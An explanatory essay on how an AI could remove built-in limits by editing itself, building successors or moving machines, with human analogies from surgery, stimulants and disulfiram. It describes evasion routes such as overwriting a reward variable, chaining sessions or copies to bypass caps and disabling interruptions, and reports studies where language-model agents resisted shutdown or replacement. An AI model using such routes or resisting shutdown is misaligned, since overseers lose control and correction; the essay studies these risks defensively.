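# Could an AI remove its built-in limits by rebuilding itself, and how hard would that be to prevent?

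## What is a built-in limit, and what would count as an AI rebuilding itself?

A built-in limit is a restriction in an AI system's own hardware, running software or trained drives. Humans have similar limits. Fatigue, hunger, pain and the need for sleep restrict what a person can do in a day, and people sometimes override them with drugs or surgery. Designers can put such limits into an AI. A chip can slow down when it gets hot, the software around a model can end a session after a fixed number of hours, and training can give a model a tendency to stop.

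An AI system consists of files and machines that a skilled engineer can alter, and current AI agents can write and run code. This is why people are interested in self-modification, which means any change a system makes to its own weights, code, runtime or hardware. Whether a capable AI could remove a limit this way depends a good deal on where in the system the limit is.

### The parts of an AI agent

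An AI model is a program that turns inputs, such as text, into outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Their behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly on the basis of examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and nobody writes them by hand. A large language model is a neural network trained on text in this way.

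An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little or no human oversight. A language model cannot do this alone. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it needs, at a minimum, memory that carries over between calls and tools for acting on the world. Engineers supply both through a surrounding program called the harness or scaffold. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts all code and configuration outside the model as harness, including tool descriptions and the cap on how much text the model may produce.

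An agent's weights and harness affect its performance differently. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues measured this in *SIA* (2026), using a system that improves an agent by changing either part. One task was to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to the correct charge out of 191. Changing only the harness raised accuracy to 50.0%, where progress stalled. Further training of the weights then raised it to 70.1%.

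The runtime is the software that executes all this. It calls the model, carries out the actions the model proposes and tracks what the agent has used. Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what engineers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the program that then runs it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* uses one name for both because, in practice, the running program keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents. The running program matters most for the study of limits. *When Agents Fail* (2026) describes the harness as a running program with six interfaces. One coordinates retries, delegation and stopping, and another enforces permissions and budgets. In that design, the model's output is only a proposal until the harness approves and executes it.

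The hardware sits underneath: the processors that do the arithmetic, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), the memory, and the machines that house them. Discussions of AI systems that change themselves can overlook hardware. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), for instance, groups what an agent can alter as the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools and its architecture, none of which covers a limit in the chip.

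### Fine-tuning, reward and utility

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights. Developers use it to adapt a model to a task or to change how it behaves. One common method is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high numerical reward and weakens behaviour that earns a low one. In the small test worlds of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent typically receives 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses one point for every step, so training favours short routes.

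A utility function is a more general way to write down a goal. It assigns a number to a course of events according to how well that course serves the agent's ends. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use the standard form, in which total utility is a sum over time:

U = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁ is the utility at the first step, u₂ at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives the near future more weight relative to the far future. A reward-seeking agent is the special case in which the utility at each step equals the reward just received. In the general form, a goal can also refer to the agent's own actions, which a reward signal alone does not allow. Developers do not write a utility function into a language model, and how closely any trained model's behaviour fits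 one is an open question. The concept is still useful because it defines exactly what it means for an agent to do better by its own goals in one situation than in another.

### One cap, built three ways

The designers of a research agent might let it read papers, write code and run experiments for only 8 hours in every 24. They could build this limit in any of three places.

A hardware limit is one that the chip or machine enforces. For the research agent, it would be a timer circuit that counts working hours and halts the processor after the eighth. That timer is hypothetical, but processors already have simpler limits of this kind. NVIDIA documents a hardware thermal slowdown that cuts a GPU's core clock speed by at least half. It also lists a separate software thermal slowdown, so a limit on heat can be enforced at more than one level. A hardware timer would work regardless of the model's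 output, and rewriting the agent's instructions would not change it.

A runtime limit sits in the software that runs the model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service for running agents that has a limit similar to the eight-hour cap. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, each session runs by default in its own small virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, which shuts down after 8 hours (28,800 seconds). The timer starts when the machine does, and nothing can reset it, but the session can resume on a fresh machine with a fresh timer. The limit therefore applies only to each machine, and three machines in a row would keep the research agent running around the clock. To hold the agent to 8 hours in 24, a scheduler would have to count its hours across every machine it used, then block new machines until the day was over.

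A customer can change the AWS timer on an existing agent with one command. AWS allows lifetimes from 60 seconds up to 8 hours on the small virtual machines, or up to 14 days on another type. A runtime limit therefore depends on who has permission to edit it. If the research agent's own tools included that command, the agent could change its own time limit within the range AWS allows.

An internal drive works through what the system seeks or avoids, as hunger and pain do. To build the cap as trained tiredness, the designers would fine-tune the model with a reward that falls once the agent has worked for eight hours. Training would make the agent more likely to wind down at that point, by saving notes and closing files, and less likely to start anything new. The harness would have to supply a signal of elapsed time. The agent would still be fully able to work a ninth hour but would tend not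 to, and that tendency would be spread through the model's weights rather than located in a single line of code.

All of these differ from a rule or a monitor outside the system. A laboratory policy that agents stop after eight hours is a rule, and it has no effect until a person or a program applies it. A separate program that reads the agent's logs and cuts its connection at the eighth hour is a monitor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, makes a related distinction. It uses "control" for monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, and "alignment" for creating or modifying the AI so that it behaves as intended. By these definitions, an outside monitor is a form of control, and tiredness trained into the agent is a form of alignment. A built-in timer fits neither definition well,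 because engineers install it beforehand but it works by stopping the agent.

A rough test of whether a limit is built in is whether the agent could run without the component that imposes it. An agent runs exactly as before when its monitor is switched off, but it can't run at all without its chip, runtime or weights. To escape a monitor, an AI has to deceive or disable something else, whereas to remove a built-in limit it has to change or leave behind part of what it runs on. Some cases fit the test awkwardly. For example, an instruction telling the agent to stop after eight hours is physically part of the harness, but it works only if the model complies, which makes it more like a rule.

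### What it means to object to a limit

Here, an agent "objects" to a limit when it would achieve its goals better without that limit. Even a very simple program can object in this sense, because objecting doesn't require resentment or discomfort.

In one of Leike and colleagues' grid test worlds, an agent has to pass through a corridor square where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a longer route. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour adds 4. The agent loses one point per step, and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. On the direct route, it scores 40 if it gets through and −100 if it is interrupted, an average of −30. If it presses the button first, it scores 36 every time. Disabling the interruption scores highest, so an agent that learns from this reward has a reason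 to press the button even if it has no notion of what being stopped is like.

The research agent is in the same position if its goal is to do as much research as possible, because every idle hour reduces how much it gets done. With another goal, it might not object to the cap. An agent whose task takes two hours never reaches the cap, and one whose goal is to do good work within an eight-hour day isn't hindered by it.

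Trained tiredness is the difficult case. If stopping after eight hours is one of the agent's goals, the agent has no reason to object to it. It has a reason only when the drive to stop conflicts with something else it pursues, as when a tired person with a deadline wishes not to be tired. It is hard to tell from an agent's ordinary behaviour whether a trained drive has become one of its goals or an obstacle to them, because the agent stops on time in both cases.

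### Editing, succession and moving

Much of the theory of rational agents places the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and controller and never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. The paper's other character, Emmy, is part of the world she acts on and made of the same kind of pieces, so whatever can change those pieces can change her. Real AI systems are like Emmy. Their weights are files on a disk, and their runtime is a program on a computer that other programs can reach.

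The most literal way for an AI to rebuild itself is to edit its own parts. Everitt and colleagues give examples ranging from the Gödel machine to a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. As the rover example shows, self-modification can also be accidental and leave the system worse off. In another simulated world by Leike and colleagues, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50. The drink raises an internal setting, the rate of random actions, to 0.9, so the agent takes far longer to reach the gold.

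Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, since an agent that learns from experience is still following the procedure it started with. Other cases are harder to classify. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) discusses SEAL, a model trained to write its own fine-tuning data, so the text it produces leads to lasting changes in its weights. In the *SIA* experiments, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the rewriting and chose the training for an agent built on an OpenAI model, so one system was altering another, even though the combined loop improved itself.

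An agent can also leave itself unchanged and build a successor, a new or copied system that carries on its work and may lack the original's limit. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a problem of delegation. The first agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but the successor may be far more intelligent, which gives it all the power in another sense. If the research agent starts two copies of itself and the three work in shifts, each keeps to its eight hours but the research never stops. Whether that breaks the cap depends on whether the designers meant to limit each agent or the whole project.

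The remaining possibility is that the AI moves to another machine, with the same weights and harness and nothing edited or newly designed. A timer in the old chip would stay behind, and so would a scheduler in the old runtime, unless it also governed the new machine. Trained tiredness would move with the AI because it is in the weights.

### Wanting to and being able to

Each of these cases raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the agent would want to remove the limit, meaning that its goals favour removal strongly enough to guide what it does. The second is whether it could, given its tools, permissions and skills. Everitt and colleagues isolate the first question by assuming mathematical agents that can make any change to themselves at any moment, which no real system can do. They then ask of that ability, "will they want to use it?" A security engineer usually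 assumes the agent will try to remove the limit and asks what it can reach.

Whether an AI could remove a limit is a separate question from whether it would. A research agent with an eight-hour limit might hold the command for changing it but leave it in place because it has no use for a ninth hour. Another agent might gain a great deal from a ninth hour and remove the limit if it could, but be unable to because it runs on a chip with a sealed timer that none of its tools can touch.

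## Why would anyone give an AI limits like those of a body?

A designer who only wants an agent to stop after eight hours can use a timer. Trained tiredness takes more work to build and is harder to check, so the case for it depends on benefits that a timer lacks. Some researchers expect a machine with needs of its own to cope better with situations nobody planned for. Others hope that a machine that can be harmed would care about harm to others. Another argument is that fatigue and inner conflict restrain people who would otherwise do great damage, and that an AI will need a substitute. The support for these ideas is still mostly argument, and the experiments are small simulations.

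### Machines with something at stake

AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Man and Damasio observed that this definition leaves open whose goals they are. A living thing has its own goal of staying alive, which it pursues through homeostasis, the process of keeping internal quantities such as temperature or stored energy near a set point. Man and Damasio propose machines that work the same way, with self-preservation as a goal above any particular task.

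A scratch does little harm to a metal robot, and if its owners keep it charged and repaired, it never has to attend to its own condition. Man and Damasio therefore suggest building robots from soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a robot detects a cut as damage and has to deal with it. Signals about the robot's own state would serve the function that feelings serve in animals. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes them as expecting such a robot to solve problems creatively, whereas designers now have to program a response to each one. They also think advanced human thought grew out of the problem of staying alive.

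All this is only a proposal. It also combines the claim that homeostasis would give a machine something like feelings with the claim that it would make the machine behave more sensibly, and one could be true without the other. Only the claim about behaviour matters for limits, because a drive that makes a robot slow down when it overheats restricts the robot whether or not it feels anything.

### Tiredness as a number

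To build such a drive, engineers need a formula that turns a bodily state into a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supplied one as a theory of how animals learn. They define drive as the distance between the internal state and its set point, and reward as the fall in drive. For a single quantity, in the simplest version:

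drive = |set point − level|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the research agent with the eight-hour cap has an energy level with a set point of 100. Work lowers the level and rest raises it. At a level of 60, the agent is 40 below the set point, so its drive is 40. If it rests until the level reaches 80, the drive falls to 20 and the agent gets a reward of 20. If it keeps working and the level falls to 50, the drive rises to 50 and the agent loses 10.

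Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises these rewards over time also minimises its deviations from the set point, if it discounts the future. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends. An agent that rests from 60 to 80 and then to 100 gets 20 + 20 = 40. An agent that first works until it drops from 60 to 20 and then recovers to 100 also gets −40 + 80 = 40. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first agent gets 20 + 18 = 38 and the second gets −40 + 72 = 32, so resting early is better.

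The formula also guards against one way of gaming a drive. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose users want it to shut down, but which comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake and may stay on to keep taking them. Trained tiredness could fail like this if the designers rewarded the agent for saving notes and closing files. Under Keramati and Gutkin's definition, an agent that tires itself from 100 to 80 just to rest again gains nothing overall, because it loses 20 before it gains 20.

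Designers can also choose how strongly the drive affects the agent. Keramati and Gutkin's full formula has two adjustable constants, and some settings make drive grow with the square of the distance. Resting from 60 to 80 then earns a reward of 1,200, and resting from 80 to 100 earns only 400, much as food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. But the drive is only one factor in the agent's total reward. In the simple version, if an extra hour of research earns 30 and tiredness subtracts 10, the agent keeps working, whereas a timer would stop it regardless of the reward.

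A more serious weakness is that the reward depends on a stored number. If the agent can overwrite its energy level, it can change 60 to 100, immediately receive a reward of 40, twice what it got by resting to 80, and carry on working. This is a case of wireheading, or obtaining a reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward.

Animals can fool themselves a little in this way. On Keramati and Gutkin's account, an animal estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its hunger, so it overestimates saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. The animal stays hungry because its energy stores depend on what it digests. The research agent's energy level is only a number unless its designers connect it to something physical, such as battery charge. A robot that overwrites its battery reading still runs out of power. A body-like limit is therefore harder to fake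 when it tracks something the machine needs, but that need also gives the machine a reason to seek more of whatever satisfies it.

### From vulnerability to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, argue for giving AI real needs in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They start from two facts about bodies. A body is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its senses, limbs or the process that chooses its actions. Unless it keeps making an effort, it also drifts towards states from which it will never act again. They call such an agent vulnerable and mortal.

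Roughly, they argue that a mortal agent that wants to last should keep many options open, because it can't foresee every threat. They measure this by empowerment, meaning how much the agent's actions can influence what happens later. To keep its options open for a long time, the agent needs a good model of the world, including other agents, who can widen or narrow those options. Cooperation often leaves everyone with more options, so protecting others is useful. The agent may also come to treat reliable partners as an extension of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect it to be cautious, since an agent that has learned that some losses are permanent should avoid drastic gambles.

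The argument is weakest where it moves from an agent finding people useful to an agent caring about them. An agent that protects people because it depends on them has less reason to do so once it can manage without them, as a very capable AI might. The idea that the agent's sense of self will widen is meant to solve this problem, but it has the least evidence of any part of the argument.

Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to build vulnerability into a simulated agent. Its vision could depend on its energy, and its motors could wear out. Fatigue could temporarily disturb the numbers that govern its choices, and heat could reduce how much computation it may use. This last proposal is very close to a runtime limit, but they include it to teach the agent something about having a body and treat whether it also restrains the agent as a side issue.

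The nearest thing to a test is *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), which applies Keramati and Gutkin's reward to pairs of simulated agents. In the simplest world, one agent controls all the food. At each step it either eats or passes the food to a partner that can't feed itself. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

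Left to its own drive, the agent with the food rarely shared it, and the runs stayed short. Letting it observe its partner's energy level made no real difference. Sharing appeared only when the researchers added the partner's drive, at half weight, to the agent's own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) found the same pattern with a different kind of controller. Access to the partner's state had no effect until Sanyal connected it to the agent's own regulation. In a one-step test, the agent switched from eating food to passing it only when the connection's strength reached about 0.91. In a larger world, the connection led agents to carry food to their partners when energy needs were low, but it did not guarantee a rescue when needs were high.

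These results support the claim that designers can build concern for others into a homeostatic drive, which is more modest than what Christov-Moore and colleagues claim. Vulnerability alone did not produce that concern. The unconnected agent also had needs, and its partner's collapse ended the run for both, but it still didn't share. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that these agents were not trying to keep their long-run options open, as their theory requires. They outline a framework for studying agents that do, but leave the experiments to future work. The 0.5 in the formula is also a number in software, so an agent that could overwrite its energy level might be able to set the 0.5 to zero too.

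### An unplanned solution in a virtual Petri dish

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a more practical reason for internal drives. Programmers currently hand-write an agent's rules for stopping, retrying and checking its work, and these rules tend to break when circumstances change. Shkolnikov proposes an internal drive, the "artificial id", to determine whether the agent should continue, stop or change course. A language model would then work out how to do it.

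The experiment tests only whether a useful drive can arise in something too simple to reason. A simulated body moves around a dish that contains food. A controller with at most twenty adjustable numbers steers the body for a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near the food. When a controller's lifetime runs out, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. Controllers that stay near the food last longer and leave more copies, though none receives a reward or an instruction to find it.

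In the first world, a rough guidance signal already pushed the body towards the food, and the controllers could use sensors to steer it the rest of the way. Selection instead produced a nearly constant backward push, which kept the body too slow for its heading to change and, combined with the guidance, held it just inside the feeding area. Shkolnikov showed that a fixed push with no sensors gave the same improvement. A hand-built controller that used the sensors did better, so selection had found an easy solution but not the best one.

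This differs from writing 100 into the energy variable, because the body really was near the food and the drive was measuring the right thing. The controllers satisfied the drive in a way the designer hadn't planned for. The research agent might do something similar by handing its work to a copy whose energy level is still full.

Shkolnikov then made the guidance out of date, and the controllers did learn to use their sensors. They kept the body near the food between 68% and 86% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the best fixed push. When Shkolnikov reversed left and right in the food sensor, populations that could no longer adapt kept the body near the food less than 1% of the time, while those that could still adapt recovered and did better than the fixed push in all three runs.

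That ability to relearn is the main attraction of an adaptive drive, but it also makes the drive a poor place to keep a restriction. If breaking a rule helps an agent persist, continued adaptation may gradually remove the rule. Shkolnikov says the mechanism implies this risk, though it has not yet been demonstrated, and recommends keeping hard constraints and permissions outside the drive. The drive could influence what the agent attempts, while separate, predictable software would decide which attempts go ahead. The drive should not be able to widen its own permissions, issue itself credentials or erase the record of its actions.

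The experiment can't show how well this arrangement would work, because Shkolnikov did not build it. The results come from three runs of very small controllers, none of which modified itself. They do show that a drive can work exactly as designed and still produce behaviour its designer didn't want.

### Burnout as a brake

One forum author reaches a similar recommendation from human psychology. The author argues that people's basic drives belong to old biological machinery that the planning mind can suppress but can't rewrite. Keeping up a pretense that conflicts with those drives takes so much energy that people burn out. As a result, evolution has made it nearly impossible for a person to be highly capable, stable and deceptive at once. An AI's drives would be software, so it could edit any drive that got in its way and feel no strain. The author concludes that designers should put the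 essential constraints in a protected layer that the planning part of the system can't write to, and let that layer halt the planning part.

The argument covers only future systems that can change their own goals, and it is presented as a theory with predictions still to be tested. Its premise about burnout looks wrong, or at least much too strong. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, while working for the FBI. Bernard Madoff ran his investment fraud for well over a decade. Exhaustion did not stop either man from keeping up an elaborate deception in a demanding job. Someone who believes in a harmful cause may feel no inner conflict. Burnout is also common among conscientious people in hard jobs, such as nurses and teachers.

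The author responds to the counterexample of psychopaths by arguing that they still have the brake, but it engages at a higher threshold. Without an independent way to measure the threshold, that argument could explain away almost any counterexample. People can also override some of their drives with drugs, so human limits are less fixed than the theory requires.

However, the recommendation would hold even if burnout had never stopped anyone from acting. The energy variable shows that an agent that can write to its own drive can satisfy the drive without changing its behaviour. That is reason enough to keep the variable, and any constraint that relies on it, where the agent can't change them.

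### A drive to survive and the off switch

Christov-Moore and colleagues, who favor giving AI body-like limits, acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares priorities with people. According to Science News, Man and Damasio respond that a robot with empathy, whose feelings depended on the feelings of others, would behave ethically.

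Neither reply shows that such a machine would let people turn it off. Empathy could even lead it to resist shutdown, if it believed that people would be worse off without it. In Christov-Moore and colleagues' terms, an agent that can never act again has zero empowerment, so an agent built to maximise empowerment has a strong reason to avoid permanent shutdown. It also has a reason to object to many of the body-like limits their theory is meant to justify, such as an eight-hour cap, because they reduce what it can do.

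*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) provides some evidence on how language models behave when their survival is at stake. The researchers put models from 2024 and 2025 in a simulated world where agents use up energy and die when it reaches zero. The prompts did not tell the agents to survive. When instructed to fetch treasure, GPT-4o always complied if the path was safe, but complied in only a third of trials if the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions. In a separate test with no food, GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. The percentages suggest about six trials per model, so the differences between models are rough.

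More recently, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated user asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown or handing its work to a replacement. An episode counts as self-preservation if the agent acts to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. This happened in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was most common, at 69%, when the agent had to give up access or computing power. Self-preservation blocked the outcome the user wanted in 24% of episodes when the agent faced a severe consequence such as deletion, and in 12% when it faced only a restriction.

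The agents in these tests had no homeostatic drive, so the tests can't show what adding one would do. But the agents sometimes resisted anyway, and more often when they had more to lose. Designers who deliberately made an agent mortal would give it more to lose.

How much this matters depends partly on whether capable agents would protect themselves anyway. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent survives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent has many goals, and showing that survival helps with one of them doesn't show that it serves them all together. If that objection is right, many agents would have no particular reason to resist shutdown, and a survival drive would give them one. Even if it is wrong, the drive would make survival an end in itself, so the agent would have a reason to keep running after it had finished its work.

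Tiredness creates much less of this problem than mortality does, and a designer can include one without the other. The research agent's energy formula rewards it for resting and contains no term for staying switched on. The designer could count time switched off as rest, so that an overnight shutdown would satisfy the drive. The agent might still object to the shutdown because of its research goal, but its tiredness would give it a reason to accept.

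## How far can people override their own biological drives, and does the comparison carry over?

Nobody has built a capable AI with a working form of hunger or tiredness and watched it try to get rid of the drive. People have long tried to get rid of their own drives, and for a few drives doctors have followed the results over decades. Some overrides last, others wear off within months, and a few work so well that they harm the person.

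### Hunger

Bariatric surgery makes the stomach smaller or routes food past part of the gut, so a person feels full after eating less. In the Swedish Obese Subjects study, which began in 1987, 2,010 people had this surgery and 2,037 similar people received ordinary care for obesity. According to *Review of the key results from the Swedish Obese Subjects (SOS) trial* (2013), the surgery group's average weight was 23% below its starting level after 2 years, 17% below after 10 and 18% below after 20. The control group's average weight hardly changed.

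Patients regained some of the weight, and how much depended on the operation. Most had a gastroplasty, in which the surgeon staples off a small stomach pouch with a narrow outlet. *Effects of bariatric surgery on mortality in Swedish obese subjects* (2007) reports that their average weight loss peaked at 25% a year or two after surgery and was 16% at ten years, so they had regained more than a third of the lost weight. Gastric bypass also reroutes the gut and changes the hormones it releases. Bypass patients' average loss peaked at 32% and was still 25% at ten years.

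Over an average of 10.9 years, the surgery group's death rate was 29% lower than the control group's, after adjustment for age, sex and other risks. *Evaluation of clinical relevance of weight nadirs and weight regain* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.0 extra years of life. Part of this difference may come from the kind of people who chose surgery. The data on deaths are almost complete, but the late weight figures are less reliable. *Obstructive Sleep Apnea Following Bariatric Surgery* (Arnetorp, Peltonen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 43% of the surviving surgery patients came to the 20-year examination.

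Semaglutide reduces appetite without surgery by imitating GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2022), in *Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide*, followed 327 people for a year after a 68-week trial of weekly injections. Those on the drug lost 17.3% of their weight during treatment. A year after it ended, they had regained 11.6 percentage points, about two-thirds of the loss, and weighed 5.6% less than when they started.

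These people lost their diet and exercise counselling on the same day as the drug, so the regain might have had two causes. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Marchetti, Campisano and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that separated them. Everyone took semaglutide for 20 weeks, then a random group switched to a placebo, and counselling continued for all. Over the next 48 weeks, those who switched gained 6.9% in weight, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 7.9%. In a similar trial of a related drug, tirzepatide, the group that switched gained 14.0% in a year. The drugs evidently suppress appetite only while people take them.

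### Fatigue

Fatigue can stop a person whose muscles can still work. *Palmar Cooling as a Thermoregulatory Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence that the brain drives the muscles less strongly as core body temperature nears 39 to 40 °C, even though the muscles can still contract. This probably keeps the body from heating up further.

Stimulants can weaken that protection. Roelands, Hasegawa and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of acute dopamine reuptake inhibition on performance*, gave eight well-trained male cyclists either a placebo or 20 mg of methylphenidate (Ritalin). Each man rode for an hour at a fixed, moderate power and then did a time trial. At 18 °C the drug made no difference. At 30 °C the men finished the trial in 38.1 minutes on the drug and 45.4 minutes on the placebo. On the drug, their core temperatures passed 40 °C, yet they did not rate the effort or the heat as any worse.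 Roelands and colleagues warned that such drugs may raise the risk of heat illness.

The drug changed how the ride felt but did not cool the riders. An agent that overwrites its own record of its energy level and keeps working while its battery runs down would be in much the same position.

In *Exercising with reserve*, Swart, Lamberts and colleagues (2008) asked eight elite cyclists to ride at a constant level of felt effort, 16 on a scale from 6 to 20. On 10 mg of methylphenidate, the cyclists rode about 32% longer before their power fell to 70% of its starting value. Swart and colleagues concluded that fatigue normally stops people while they still have something in reserve. If so, the drug lets riders use more of that reserve without enlarging it, which leaves them less for an emergency.

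The evidence on performance is thin. The study had only eight riders, and its result in the heat only just reached statistical significance. Berezanskaya, Cade and colleagues (2022), in *ADHD Prescription Medications and Their Effect on Athletic Performance*, found nine usable trials of stimulants and similar drugs, six of which showed some improvement. The antidepressant bupropion, which acts on some of the same brain chemicals, helped in only one of their three trials of it. Watson (2005), in *Possible neurological mechanisms of fatigue during prolonged exercise in a warm environment*, had earlier measured a 9% gain from bupropion at 30 °C, again with a higher core temperature and no change in how hard the ride felt.

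Caffeine can also make a rider hotter without helping him last longer. *Caffeine ingestion compromises thermoregulation and does not improve cycling time to exhaustion* (2024) reported this result in twelve men who cycled to exhaustion at 35 °C after taking caffeine or a placebo. In cycling's best-known death involving stimulants and heat, the British rider Tom Simpson collapsed on Mont Ventoux on a very hot day in the 1967 Tour de France with amphetamines in his body. His death fits the laboratory results, but one case can't show how much the drug contributed.

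### Pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, which shows what life is like when a drive is missing. Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, traced the condition in three families from northern Pakistan to mutations in a single gene that pain-sensing nerves need to send signals. The study began with a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street. According to their account, quoted in Bownds (2006), he put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died after jumping off a roof around his fourteenth birthday, before the researchers could examine him.

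Ordinary injuries are a more constant danger than stunts. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2010) describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. When she broke a bone in her foot at four, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and did not X-ray the foot for weeks. Such injuries build up, and according to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* (2018), they help shorten affected children's lives.

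The larger figures come from a related condition in which people neither feel pain nor sweat. Among 181 patients in *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* (2024), 75% had injured themselves, for example by biting, and 64% had fractures or deformed joints. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) mentions earlier estimates that nearly 20% of children with the condition died before the age of three, though some of those deaths were due to overheating rather than the lack of pain. Survival has also improved as doctors have learned to diagnose the condition early and watch for injuries.

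Knowledge can partly replace pain. By the age of five, the British girl had stopped biting her fingers because adults had explained why she shouldn't, and the sight of blood upset her. But she had to notice the blood, whereas pain alerts people to damage they aren't looking for, such as a broken bone inside a foot. A dental patient can do without pain for an hour because the dentist is watching the tooth.

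### Limits a person may not want

Disulfiram, a drug for people who drink too much, acts as a limit added to the body. It blocks an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, so anyone who drinks while taking it soon has a flushed face, a pounding heart and nausea. The prospect of these symptoms deters drinking without removing the wish to drink, and the drug's effect wears off some days after the person stops taking the tablets.

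Disulfiram tablets work poorly when patients take them unsupervised. Fuller and colleagues (1986), in *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism*, randomly assigned 605 men to a normal dose, a dose too small to have any effect, or none. Roughly a fifth of the men stayed sober for the year, with no significant difference between the groups. Those who took their tablets regularly were more likely to stay sober, even when the tablets had no effect. These men probably already wanted to stop drinking.

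Supervision makes a large difference. Azrin and colleagues (1982), in *Alcoholism treatment by disulfiram and community reinforcement therapy*, studied 43 outpatients. Six months after an ordinary prescription, patients had stopped taking disulfiram and were drinking on most days. Another group took the tablet at a set time while someone close to them watched. Those who lived with a partner stayed almost completely sober, but single patients got little from the routine unless they also had broader help with work, friends and family.

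*Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner et al., 2014) pooled 22 trials and also found a much larger effect with supervision. Disulfiram outperformed the control treatment only in trials where patients knew what they were taking. Part of that benefit may not be real, since patients and doctors who know the treatment may report better results. But blinded trials can also miss a real benefit, because disulfiram works mainly by making patients fear the reaction they would have if they drank. Patients on placebo fear the same reaction, so both groups may drink less.

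A person can also get around a limit without removing it. Stomach stapling (gastroplasty) restricts solid food, but milkshakes and melted ice cream pass through easily. Sugerman and colleagues (1987) suspected that this explained some of the operation's disappointing results, so they compared it with gastric bypass in 40 patients. A year after gastroplasty, patients who ate a lot of sweets had lost about 36% of their excess weight, and the others about 57%. After bypass, which often makes sugary food cause nausea and dizziness, sweet-eaters lost as much as the others. Later work on adjustable stomach bands did not find that sweet-eating predicts failure, so the habit may matter less than Sugerman and colleagues thought. Even so, gastroplasty leaves a gap, because it limits volume while weight depends on calories. An eight-hour cap that applies to each machine separately has a similar gap.

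### Owning a drive

Whether a limit like disulfiram lasts depends on what the drinker thinks of his own craving. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagines two drug addicts with the same physical craving. One hates the craving and struggles against it, and when he takes the drug he feels moved by a force other than his own will. The other is content to be an addict and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade.

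The two addicts differ in what Frankfurt calls second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Both want the drug, but the unwilling addict wants not to act on that desire, while the willing addict wants to act on it. The same distinction helps explain how drinkers treat the tablets. An unwilling drinker might ask his wife to watch him take one every morning, while a willing drinker under a court order will look for a way to skip it.

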